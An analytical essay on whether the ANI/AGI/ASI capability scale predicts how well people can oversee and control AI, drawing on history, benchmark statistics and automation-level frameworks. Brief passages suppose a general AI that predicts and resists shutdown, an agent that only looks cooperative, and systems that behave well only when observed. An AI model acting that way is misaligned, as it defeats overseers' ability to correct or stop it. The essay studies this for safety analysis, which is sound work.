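# Whether a single capability scale for AI can capture oversight and controllability

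## What is the narrow, general and superintelligent scale, and what is it asked to capture?

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) commonly sort AI systems into three categories by capability. Narrow AI (ANI) performs one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess or recognising faces. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) matches people across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence (ASI) far exceeds the best humans at nearly all of them. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, call these "three levels of capability". Most people read them that way, as steps on a single scale.

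People also draw conclusions from the ranking that go beyond ability. Those who talk about a coming superintelligence usually also have a view about whether anyone could supervise such a machine, change its behaviour or shut it down. But oversight and control also depend on what the machine has access to, who is watching it, and the rules and organisations around it. Can people tell from a system's place on the ranking how well they will be able to oversee, correct and stop it? The history of the ranking is a useful place to begin, because the people who coined its terms had quite different worries.

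### Where the three categories came from

Superintelligence, the top level of the scale, is the oldest of the three ideas. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing warned that a machine able to think might think more intelligently than people do. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes the passage, in which Turing adds that people should feel humbled as a species even if they could keep such machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments".

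I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good expected little of interest to happen at the human level itself. B. V. Bowden had told British television viewers in 1962 that building a machine with the intelligence of a man was pointless, since people already have an easier way of making human brains. Good agreed that such a machine would be a poor investment, but thought that whoever could build it could probably reach ultraintelligence for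 double the price.

The term for the middle category, "artificial general intelligence", comes from a paper on arms races, Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997). The paper used it for machines that roughly match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can do the work of a human mind at practically any stage of industrial or military activity. The test was whether a system could replace people in tasks such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane, analysing intelligence data or planning a battle. Gubrud, like Good, doubted that progress would pause at the human level. Even a machine that only reproduced human reasoning would have an advantage over people, because it would not tire and its owners could make copies that needed no twenty-year education.

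The phrase did not catch on at first. Ben Goertzel's *Who coined the term "AGI"?* describes how it came back. Around 2002 Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, both AI researchers, were editing a book about machines with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial and emailed friends for a better one. Shane Legg, who had once worked for Goertzel and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Someone pointed out Gubrud's earlier use only some years later. The name also appealed because it recalled the "g factor", psychologists' term for the general ability behind scores on IQ tests.

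The futurist Ray Kurzweil had contrasted "narrow AI" with "strong AI", and Goertzel and Pennachin kept "narrow AI" as the contrast to artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, they applied the term to the great majority of AI work at the time, which consisted of programs that show intelligence in one specialised area, such as chess, medical diagnosis or theorem-proving. General-purpose AI became "less taboo" as a research subject in the 2000s but remained far from popular, according to *Artificial General Intelligence*, an overview on a Temple University website. IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence*, an explainer from the engineers' professional association, still defines AGI by contrast with narrow AI, as competence that carries over from one domain to another without retraining for each task.

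The term for the top of the scale comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined a superintelligence in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in almost every area, from social skills and wisdom to creative work in science. His definition allows for a network of computers but excludes companies and the scientific community. Although these can do things that no individual can, they are not intellects, and they do worse than a single brain at many tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation. Organisations therefore have no place on the scale, however powerful they are. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* shortens the definition to an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in virtually every domain of interest, according to *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, the Institute for Law & AI's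 review of 101 definitions.

These definitions combine two dimensions in one scale. Moving from narrow to general AI means handling a wider range of tasks, while moving from general AI to superintelligence mostly means performing better at them. A chess program can therefore play far better than any human and still rank at the bottom, because it is narrow. Goertzel distinguishes the generality of an intelligence from its degree, and adds that no real system will ever be totally general.

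### The condition that Good attached

Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is not part of his definition, so a machine that far surpassed every human intellect would be ultraintelligent whether or not it was docile. Good found it curious that people so seldom mentioned the need for docility outside science fiction. He also tried to estimate the machine's value, using the economist John Maynard Keynes's value to the world as the unit. His estimate was a "megakeynes", though he acknowledged that "the sign is uncertain".

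In Good's condition, the instructions for control come from the machine. A more intelligent machine would presumably give better instructions, so greater intelligence would make control easier as long as the machine was willing to help. Good's sentence therefore does not support the idea that control must decline as intelligence rises. On his account, control depends on whether the machine is docile, and he offered no argument that an ultraintelligent machine would or would not be.

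Good had named other conditions in earlier papers. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that the explosion might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations, since several might come into conflict. Good also supposed, however, that if America and Russia built one each, the two machines would probably decide to join up. Measuring a machine's intelligence would not settle any of the questions Good raised over six years: what the machine aims at, who is in charge of it and whether it helps them.

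In 1997, Gubrud worried about the danger of obedient machines. People get tired, make mistakes and resist being "herded into senseless wars". Once computers replaced human brains throughout arms production and combat, a government could order the whole system into action "without delay or resistance". Even if each machine obeyed its owner perfectly, rival states might drift into a war that none of them could stop. Gubrud looked to arms control, mutual inspection and an international security system for a remedy, rather than to the design of the machines.

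The ranking that grew out of this work kept the levels of intelligence but dropped the conditions. According to a Gizmodo article, people who quote Good's paragraph almost always omit the words about control, and one online collection of his quotations does so by putting a full stop after "need ever make". Bostrom's definitions don't mention control either. His 2014 book discusses control at length and sorts possible systems into oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools, but that is a separate classification. Some recent versions of the ranking again include an assumption about control. O'Neill and colleagues describe ASI as a system that surpasses people in virtually all domains and "can potentially set its own goals". The second part of that description is about how independently the system acts, which is not a level of ability.

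### Minds, and the models of 2026

Kurzweil's term "strong AI" can be confused with an older distinction between strong and weak AI, which is unrelated to the ranking. The philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" for the thesis that a computer with the right program really is a mind and literally understands things. Philosophers use "weak AI" for the more modest thesis that machines could act as if they were intelligent. Searle rejected the strong thesis, but someone who agrees with him can still expect superintelligence, since a machine might outperform everyone at everything without understanding anything. Gubrud wrote that AGI need not be conscious, and Bostrom left the question open for superintelligence. The Institute for Law & AI found a third use of "strong AI", as a joint name for AGI and superintelligence.

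In December 2026 the strongest models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, often finish programming work that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. People still disagree about which category these models belong in. O'Neill and colleagues report that most experts class systems like ChatGPT as narrow AI, while others think current models have passed that level. Part of the disagreement is about definitions. The Institute for Law & AI lists about twenty definitions of AGI. Under one of the looser ones, an AGI handles a broad range of tasks satisfactorily, which today's models plainly do, while a stricter one requires it to perform every task that a human can. The meaning of "narrow" is also unsettled. O'Neill and colleagues define narrow AI as performing "a single narrow function", which hardly describes a program that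 drafts contracts, proves theorems and writes code. Experts who call such a program narrow seem to mean only that it is not yet AGI. The models' abilities are also uneven. O'Neill and colleagues report that on a test framework covering ten cognitive domains, GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, with good results in mathematics, reading and writing and poor ones in long-term memory storage and speed. Newer models have since overtaken both, but such an uneven profile has no obvious place on a three-step ranking. People also tend to treat "real AGI" as always around the corner and hardly ever as something already in production, a habit the Institute for Law & AI links to the so-called AI effect.

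### Capability and the properties it might capture

The properties that people care about need separate names. Capability is what a system can do when it has the chance and tries. A taxi driver's capability, for example, includes getting a car safely down an icy mountain road. Propensity is what a system tends to do when it has several options, such as the driver's tendency to speed when running late. Two equally skilled drivers can differ completely in propensity, and a driving test may not reveal the difference because both will behave well in front of the examiner.

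Autonomy is how far someone has set a system up to act without a person's involvement. A taxi firm that dictates every turn by radio allows its drivers less autonomy than one that gives them only an address. The drivers' skill may influence which method a firm prefers, but the firm makes the choice. A related idea is the action surface, the set of actions a system can take given its tools, permissions and access. A driver with the keys to one cab has a smaller action surface than a driver with the keys to the depot.

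Controllability is how reliably people can direct, correct and stop a system, including when it would do otherwise. A taxi driver is controllable in this sense if he reliably stops when the passenger says "pull over", even when he would rather finish the trip. If he always happens to want what the passenger wants, he will look controllable on every journey, and nobody will learn what he does when they disagree. In the extreme case, called loss of control, an AI system acts outside effective human control and people find it hard or impossible to regain it.

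An oversight structure consists of who watches a system, what they can see, when they see it and what they have the power to do. A dispatcher who follows a cab on a live map and can take the driver off the road provides much stronger oversight than a clerk who reads complaints about the same driver a week later. The overseer's ability also matters, since a passenger who has never driven may not be able to tell a skilful manoeuvre from a reckless one. The capability gap is the difference in ability between a system and whoever oversees it.

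Institutional arrangements are the rules, organisations and divisions of authority that the system and its overseers work within. For the taxi, these include the city that issues licences, the insurer that raises premiums after a crash, and perhaps a rule that bars complaint investigators from taking a share of the fares.

A firm can change most of these things without changing the driver's skill. This doesn't show that capability and control are independent for AI, because human drivers all fall within a modest range of ability. No driver is clever enough to defeat every dispatcher, inspector and judge in the city, but the upper part of the AI ranking describes systems with roughly that much advantage over people.

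### Three senses of "capture"

A scale can capture a property if a system's place on the scale determines the property's value, limits it to a range, or predicts it on average. These claims differ in strength and need different evidence. Here, *c* stands for a system's place on the scale and *k* for its controllability.

To say that capability fixes controllability means that controllability (*k*) is a function of capability (*c*), or *k* = *f*(*c*), just as a square's area is a function of the length of its side. Any two systems at the same point on the scale would then be equally easy to control, regardless of their tools, their overseers and the law. A single pair of systems at the same point that differ in controllability would refute the claim.

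A scale limits a property when the property's value *k* must lie between a lower bound *L*(*c*) and an upper bound *U*(*c*), and at least one of these bounds changes with the level *c* on the scale. For example, the size of a bottle limits how much wine it holds without fixing the amount. In AI, such a limit might mean that no arrangement could make a system reliably stoppable above a certain level of capability, while below that level some systems would be stoppable and others not. A badly controlled narrow system would be consistent with this limit. To refute the limit, a critic would have to show that good control remains possible at high levels of capability too, and would have to rely on argument alone where nobody has yet built the systems.

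Prediction is weaker still. It requires only that the average of *k* among systems at *c* changes with *c*, as average weight changes with height. Individual exceptions don't refute such a claim, but it needs a population of systems to average over, and it may stop holding when conditions change. Suppose the most capable models all came from the companies with the largest safety teams. High capability would then predict good oversight, but only until a careless company caught up. Even if *c* limits *k*, it may not predict *k*, just as a bottle's size limits how much it can hold but may not predict how much is in it.

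### A chess engine and a worm

Stockfish is a chess program that plays far better than any human and is about as easy to control as software can be. The user gives it a position and it returns a move, which is the only thing it can do. It stops when the user closes the window.

The Morris worm had almost no intelligence. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released the small program on 2 November 1988. It copied itself from computer to computer over the early internet by guessing passwords and exploiting flaws in common network software. Morris meant it to spread quietly, so it checked whether a machine already had a copy running. Administrators might have faked a "yes" to keep it out, so Morris had it install itself anyway one time in seven. That rate was so high that copies piled up and thousands of machines slowed severely. Morris and a friend tried to circulate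 instructions for killing the worm, but the network was so congested that the message came too late to help. The worm had no stop command and was running on computers Morris had no authority over, so their administrators had to disconnect and clean them.

Both programs sit at or below the bottom step of the ranking but near opposite ends of controllability, so a system's place on the scale does not fix how well people can control it. The difference came from what each program could reach and who could stop it. If a programmer packed a copy of Stockfish inside a worm, that copy would play chess just as well but be impossible to recall. These two cases were hand-picked, so they don't show how capability and controllability are related on average.

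The obvious objection is that neither program is general. Stockfish is superhuman only at chess, which has no bearing on control, and it has no information about anything else, including the power switch on the machine it runs on. A system closer to AGI would have abilities that do bear on control. It could use information about shutdowns to predict when its overseers would order one and, if it tended to resist, find arguments or technical means to prevent it. Turing's remedy of cutting the power at strategic moments works only if people recognise those moments and can still reach the switch. On this view, the hard cases are all higher on the scale, and the ease of controlling a chess engine is poor evidence about them.

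Anyone who argues this way has given up the claim that capability determines controllability, at least among narrow systems. They propose instead that the measures that keep a chess program under control fail one by one as systems become more general, until perhaps none works. Examples from the low end of the scale cannot settle whether that is true. Settling it would require an account of which abilities defeat which controls, and evidence from the general-purpose models that people already use.

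## Can AI capability itself be measured on one scale?

Anyone who claims that capability fixes, limits or predicts controllability assumes that a single number, *c*, can represent how capable a system is. But a model that writes excellent code might be mediocre at chemistry, so its rank would depend on the subject. Researchers can check how often this happens because companies and independent testers run many models on the same benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks on which each model gets a score.

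Benchmark scores mostly support using a single scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank AI models. A rank correlation of 1 means two benchmarks rank the models identically, and 0 means their rankings are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, such as mathematics and coding. A model's rank on one benchmark is therefore typically almost as good a guide to its rank on a benchmark in another category as to its rank on one in the same category.

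People show a similar pattern. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He explained this by a general ability called *g*, or the g factor, which the name AGI brings to mind.

### How 39 benchmarks become one number

Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) on this agreement between benchmarks. The index combined 39 of them when Epoch first studied its statistics, and Epoch AI's *Overview* now puts the number at 41. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. Together they predict the model's score:

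expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

This is a logistic curve, shaped like a stretched S. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises as capability passes that point.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty. On ARC-AGI, 0.21 × 4.6 is about 0.97, which the formula converts to an expected score of 72%. The same model's expected score on WeirdML is 59%. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 more on WeirdML.

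A computer program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. A benchmark gets a high difficulty if models that do well on other benchmarks do badly on it. Epoch can therefore compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests they took. The units are arbitrary. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as Celsius used the freezing and boiling points of water.

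In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier version of the method on 179 models and 38 benchmarks. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, its predictions accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in actual scores. The researchers also compared the index with each model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. Capability scores accounted for 85% of the variation in time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. The index is clearly measuring something, but Ho and colleagues adopted the assumption that one number can cleanly capture capability because it was the simplest thing to try, and they write that this is "of course not the case".

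### How many dimensions the scores need

Epoch's index assumes one dimension, whereas principal component analysis is a way to find out how many dimensions the scores need. For example, marks in ten subjects place each pupil in a class at a point in a space with ten axes, one for each subject. If pupils who are good at one subject are good at all of them, the points form a long, thin cloud, and a teacher who knows a pupil's position along its length knows nearly everything about that pupil's marks. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the cloud is longest, which is the first principal component. A pupil's position on it is a weighted sum of the ten marks. The method then finds the longest direction at right angles to the first, and so on.

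Each component accounts for a share of the variance, the total spread of the marks. If the ten subjects were unrelated and had equal spreads, each component would account for about a tenth of the variance in a very large class. In a small class, some components would be larger by chance. Researchers therefore repeat the calculation on random numbers, a check called parallel analysis, and keep only the components larger than chance would produce.

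In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounts for about half the variance in benchmark scores. It looks like general capability because its main weights are all positive and fairly even. The second component is only slightly larger than expected by chance. Models score high on it if they are good at operating computers and working through long tasks but bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all from Anthropic's Claude family, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

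Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares each model's general score with its separate scores for software engineering and mathematics. Claude models still did better at software engineering than their general scores suggested, but the shortfall in mathematics had shrunk to one point or less for Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found an even stronger general factor in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. They used factor analysis, a relative of principal component analysis that tries to separate what the tests share from what is specific to each. Only one factor was stronger than chance would produce, and it accounted for 75% of the variance. Epoch's first component may have been smaller because its mixture of tests was broader.

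General capability predicts performance on a particular skill on average, but does not determine it. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) tested how well each of twelve benchmark scores could be predicted from the others, using 96 model configurations (some of them the same model at different reasoning settings). For four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work or the use of software tools, a simple average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variation. Using three factors instead of one raised this to 81%, but the advantage disappeared when Zhu switched to a different family of statistical methods. A buyer who knows only a model's general score can usually estimate its coding score fairly well, though the estimate will sometimes be wrong for Claude.

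### Newer models and better models

A strong general factor in benchmark data may partly reflect progress over time, because newer models beat older ones at almost everything and some benchmarks cover models from 2019 to 2025. Similarly, spelling and long-jump results would correlate closely among pupils aged six to eighteen, because older children are better at both. In Zhu's data, release date alone accounted for about half the variation in the main factor. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor on another leaderboard seemed to be a proxy for model size.

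Researchers can remove the trend by comparing each model with others of its age. When Zhu did this, the main factor's share of the variance common to the tests fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. With so few models, the true drop could have been anything from zero to more than thirty percentage points. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, made a similar correction for 19 models scored on five benchmarks, and the variance explained by one component fell from 90% to 77%. For comparison, the first component of human test scores typically explains 40–60%. A general factor therefore remains after correcting for age.

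Krakauer, a researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, argues that the correlation between benchmark scores is weakening. He grouped models by release date and compared their scores on four benchmarks covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming. One component accounted for 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 80% among those from the next six months. The share fell to 64% from September 2024, when companies began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Krakauer attributes the decline to companies starting to specialise. Before that, he argues, they had all taken the same approach of building larger models and using more data, which raised every score together.

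These percentages come from tiny samples, with eight models behind the 92%, seven behind the 80% and four behind the 64%. The scores of four models always fit into a three-dimensional space, however many tests there are, so the first component would explain at least a third of the variance even if every score were random. Krakauer acknowledges that parallel analysis is impossible for the group of four. In the groups where it was possible, it never confirmed a second factor.

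Ceiling effects may also have contributed to the decline. Once all the leading models score above 90% on a test, the small differences that remain are mostly noise, which doesn't correlate across tests. Krakauer's comparison on five benchmarks, where the share fell from 92% to 77%, is slightly stronger evidence because it stops before the reasoning models, but it has only seven models in each period. Zhu's leaderboard from July 2026 is larger and more recent, and parallel analysis still found a single factor in it. Overall, the rise in Krakauer's title is more believable than the fall.

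### One ability, or many that companies improve together

Even a strong general factor doesn't explain why the scores move together. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one, but the scores still rise together because customers want all the abilities and developers fund work on them all. Epoch AI points out that benchmark results look much the same in both worlds.

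The history of AI contains evidence for both accounts. DeepMind's AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else, which fits the contingent account. Early large language models learned only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, yet they overtook specialised programs at many language tasks, which fits the deep account better. Epoch counts Claude's profile as weak evidence for the contingent account, since Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Developers also spend heavily on training material for particular industries, which would be odd if performance on every task depended on a single ability. But that training might still carry over to other tasks.

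A good test would use a benchmark for a skill that no developer has trained for. Outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't easily tell which skills qualify. One candidate is a complicated board game that Epoch AI uses to test whether models learn from their own attempts. Early results in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) suggest that they struggle to. Another candidate is creativity. *AGC-Bench* (2026) reports a general creativity factor across 83 models, and the factor remains after a statistical correction for reasoning ability.

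If the general factor is deep, an overseer can expect a model with a higher score to also be better at planning, persuasion and breaking into computers, whether or not its developer wanted that. If it is contingent, a developer could leave some of these abilities undeveloped, so two models with the same score could pose quite different problems. The general factor was also estimated from language models, nearly all of them built for general use. A chess engine such as Stockfish would fit the pattern very badly, and Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may receive low scores despite being very capable in their own field.

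### Profiles in place of a single number

The rankings so far compare models with each other. The steps from narrow AI to AGI and superintelligence compare models with people, which is harder to do on one scale because people and models find different things difficult. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models pattern-completion puzzles in a text version and an image version, and the models did better on the text version. People average about 81% on the image version, but nine volunteers scored only about 43% on the text version. Epoch's formula gives each test a single difficulty, but the text version would have to be harder than the image version for people and easier for models.

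Some researchers therefore measure abilities separately. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, psychologists' leading account of human cognition, and scores each out of ten points. GPT-4 scored 27% in total and GPT-5, released two years later, scored 57%, but neither received any points for storing new long-term memories.

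Hendrycks and colleagues still add the ten results together, and the total depends on their choice of equal weights. Someone who thinks a system is hardly general if it can't remember last week's work might make memory storage worth half the total. GPT-5 scored zero on memory storage and earned 57 of the 90 points available for the other nine abilities, so the same model's score would fall from 57% to 32%.

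Google DeepMind's Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose a profile without a total. The proposal follows the company's earlier Levels of AGI, which graded systems by both depth and breadth of ability. It lists ten faculties:

- perception, generation, attention, learning and memory
- reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning
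- problem solving and social cognition, which combine several of the others

Testers would give the same private tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults who had at least finished secondary school. They would then report the percentage of people the system outperformed in each of the ten faculties. A system below the human median in even one faculty would probably struggle with some ordinary work.

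Profiles of this kind can rank only some pairs of systems. If system A is at least as good as system B in every faculty and better in at least one, A is more capable under any sensible weighting. If A reasons better but B learns better, ranking them requires a judgment about which faculty matters more. Comparisons between uneven systems will often require such a judgment.

Measuring AI capability also requires deciding what to test. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies deploy models that way. They admit that a model's apparent intelligence then depends on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. The same model may therefore have several positions on the scale, depending on that software.

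### A definition with only one number

One of DeepMind's authors, Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI to Goertzel, once took the opposite approach. With Marcus Hutter, he proposed a formula in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that gives every possible agent a single score. The informal version is that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formal version is

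Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

Here *π* is the agent and Υ (upsilon) is its intelligence. The sum runs over every environment *μ* that a computer could simulate. *V*, which is at most 1, is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. *K* is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count more.

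With just two environments, of 3 and 5 bits, the weights would be 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that collected 0.8 in the simpler environment and 0.2 in the other would score 0.106. An agent with the opposite results would score 0.05. The real sum has infinitely many terms, and no program can calculate *K* in general, so testers can only approximate the result. The definition still puts all agents in one order. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) explains that the top place goes by definition to AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter had described earlier. The order comes from the weights Legg and Hutter chose, and it would exist even if abilities were unrelated.

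Goals enter the formula only through the environments, each of which has its own rewards. One environment might reward the agent for every tree it plants and another for every tree it fells. The programs that describe them would be almost the same length, so both would carry almost the same weight, and an agent with a high score would probably do well in both. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter argue that an agent's intelligence would have no observable consequences without an objective, which is why their measure needs goals, though not any particular ones.

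The score does not show which goal an agent would pursue without rewards. An agent that cares about the reward would get the same score as one that collects it only to look cooperative. An agent that could earn the reward but refused to would look incapable.

### What a capability factor cannot show

Benchmark studies also leave out oversight and controllability. They use principal component analysis to find patterns among test scores, and the tests cover knowledge, reasoning, programming and similar skills. None of them measures whether a model stops when told to or behaves the same way when nobody is watching. Burnell and colleagues explicitly exclude propensities, such as a system's tendency to take risks, from their profile, and say that testers need separate tools for them.

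Adding a test of control to the table would not be enough either. Suppose twelve capability tests agreed perfectly, and a thirteenth column, unrelated to the others, measured how reliably each model stops on command. If every column had the same spread, the first component would still account for twelve thirteenths of the variance, or 92%. A researcher could truthfully report that one factor explained nearly all the variance in the table, even though that factor contained no information about stopping. To find out whether *c* predicts *k*, researchers have to measure both in the same systems and check directly how they correlate, as some have begun to do with safety tests.

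## Does a more capable system have to be more autonomous?

Some definitions make autonomy rise with capability by definition. OpenAI's definition of AGI, one of nine compared in *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), requires "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system that could do any job but waited for permission before each step would not qualify. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) treats autonomy as a capacity to operate without outside guidance, which makes it one more ability to test.

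The question is worth asking only if autonomy depends on how people set up a system rather than on what it can do. A trainee surgeon, for example, may be able to remove an appendix alone months before the hospital allows it. In the 1970s, engineers began working out how this distinction applies to machines.

### Ten levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, described ten ways to divide control of an underwater vehicle's mechanical arms between a remote operator and a computer. In the version that later became standard, the person does everything at level 1. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a shortlist at level 3, and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it in time. At level 7 it acts first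 and reports afterwards. It reports only when asked at level 8 and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the person completely.

Nothing in this list concerns intelligence, so a cheap thermostat, which turns the heating on without asking or telling anyone, belongs near the top. A machine can also move between levels. An arm that MIT engineers were developing in the same period could unscrew a nut and drop it into a box at the press of a button, but the operator could take over at any moment by pulling on the control stick. But many engineers read the ten levels as a progression toward full automation. Sheridan later said he was surprised by how seriously people had taken them.

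Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, replaced the single scale with four. A machine can gather information, analyse it, choose an action and carry it out, and designers can automate each stage to a different degree. A hospital might let software read every scan and flag anything suspicious, but leave the choice of treatment to a doctor. On this account, better technology does not settle what to automate. Designers should decide that mainly by how automation affects people's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skills. The machine's reliability and the consequences of its mistakes are secondary criteria. Even four scales may be too simple, since Jamieson and Skraaning accept that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems.

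### Washing machines, drones and land mines

In *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, Huang, Messina and Albus (2007) explained that how often people intervene is not enough to measure a system's autonomy. Their example was a washing machine, which runs a whole cycle without help, though people don't think of it as highly autonomous. Their framework, a project of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, scores robots on three axes: mission complexity, environmental difficulty, and independence from people. A washing machine scores well only on independence. Users could average the three scores into a single index, but Huang and colleagues thought the index would probably be over-simplified.

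Huang and colleagues' framework still mixes autonomy with capability. They define autonomy as a system's own ability to sense, plan, decide and act, and they rate a robot as more independent the better it does these things. It is unclear how they would score a robot that can find its own way through a collapsed building but must wait for instructions at every corner.

The US Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) advised the Pentagon to stop using levels of autonomy. The armed services had spent a good deal of time and money defining such levels and turning them into development plans. The task force that wrote the report thought the services had misread Sheridan, whose levels described how a person and a machine were interacting at a given moment. Planners had treated the levels as steps of increasing difficulty and assumed that a vehicle would stay on one step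 for a whole mission. But a mission consists of many functions, some running at the same time, and people and computers may share each one differently. For example, a drone can hold its course by itself while a person decides where to point its camera.

The task force also complained that levels drew attention to the computer and away from the people working with it. It was not uncommon for 170 people to support a combat air patrol by unmanned aircraft. The task force suggested that designers instead ask who does what in each phase of a mission and at each rank, from the pilot to the mission commander. Designers should also ask what they give up with each choice. For example, software that performs best in expected conditions may perform badly in unexpected ones.

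These advisers thought the military was neglecting automation that already worked, including automatic take-off and landing. The task force estimated that letting the Predator drone take off and land by itself could save 30% of its operating costs. It blamed the neglect on poor design, hurried deployment, poor coordination between the services and operators' distrust of the machines. The machines were less autonomous than the technology allowed, largely for organisational reasons.

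Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, wrote that the word "autonomy" causes confusion because people use it for a machine's relationship to its human controller, for the machine's complexity, and for the kind of task it has taken over. A land mine and a toaster are both simple devices that work without supervision once set, and they differ in risk only because of their tasks. Scharre and Horowitz also found that at least 30 countries had defensive weapons with modes in which the weapon acts by itself while a person supervises. Armies use these modes because some attacks come too fast for a person to respond, not because the weapons are intelligent.

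How autonomous a system is also depends on its surroundings. Scharre pointed out in *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* (War on the Rocks) that undersea vehicles could already carry out missions without direct supervision, while ground vehicles that had lost contact with their operators could not yet find their way through cluttered terrain. Autonomy is more useful under water because communication is difficult there, and it is easier to achieve because there are fewer obstacles.

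Capability therefore does not determine a system's autonomy or set an upper limit on it. A land mine has almost no capability, yet nobody supervises it, and the same was true of the Morris worm of 1988. These examples support Scharre and Horowitz's claim that their three dimensions are independent, if "independent" means that one can change without the others. The examples do not show whether more capable systems are more autonomous on average.

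### What capability unlocks

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" (Morris et al., 2023) puts capability and autonomy on separate scales. It measures capability on a grid, with performance in the rows and generality in the columns, which separates the depth and breadth that the single scale combines.

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None by AI | Calculator software | Online services in which people do the work, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk |
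| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | Emerging AGI: ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | Competent AGI: none |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | The writing checker Grammarly, the image generator Imagen | Expert AGI: none |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | Exceptional AGI: none |
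| 5. Superhuman | Better than every person | Stockfish, the protein-structure program AlphaFold | ASI: none |

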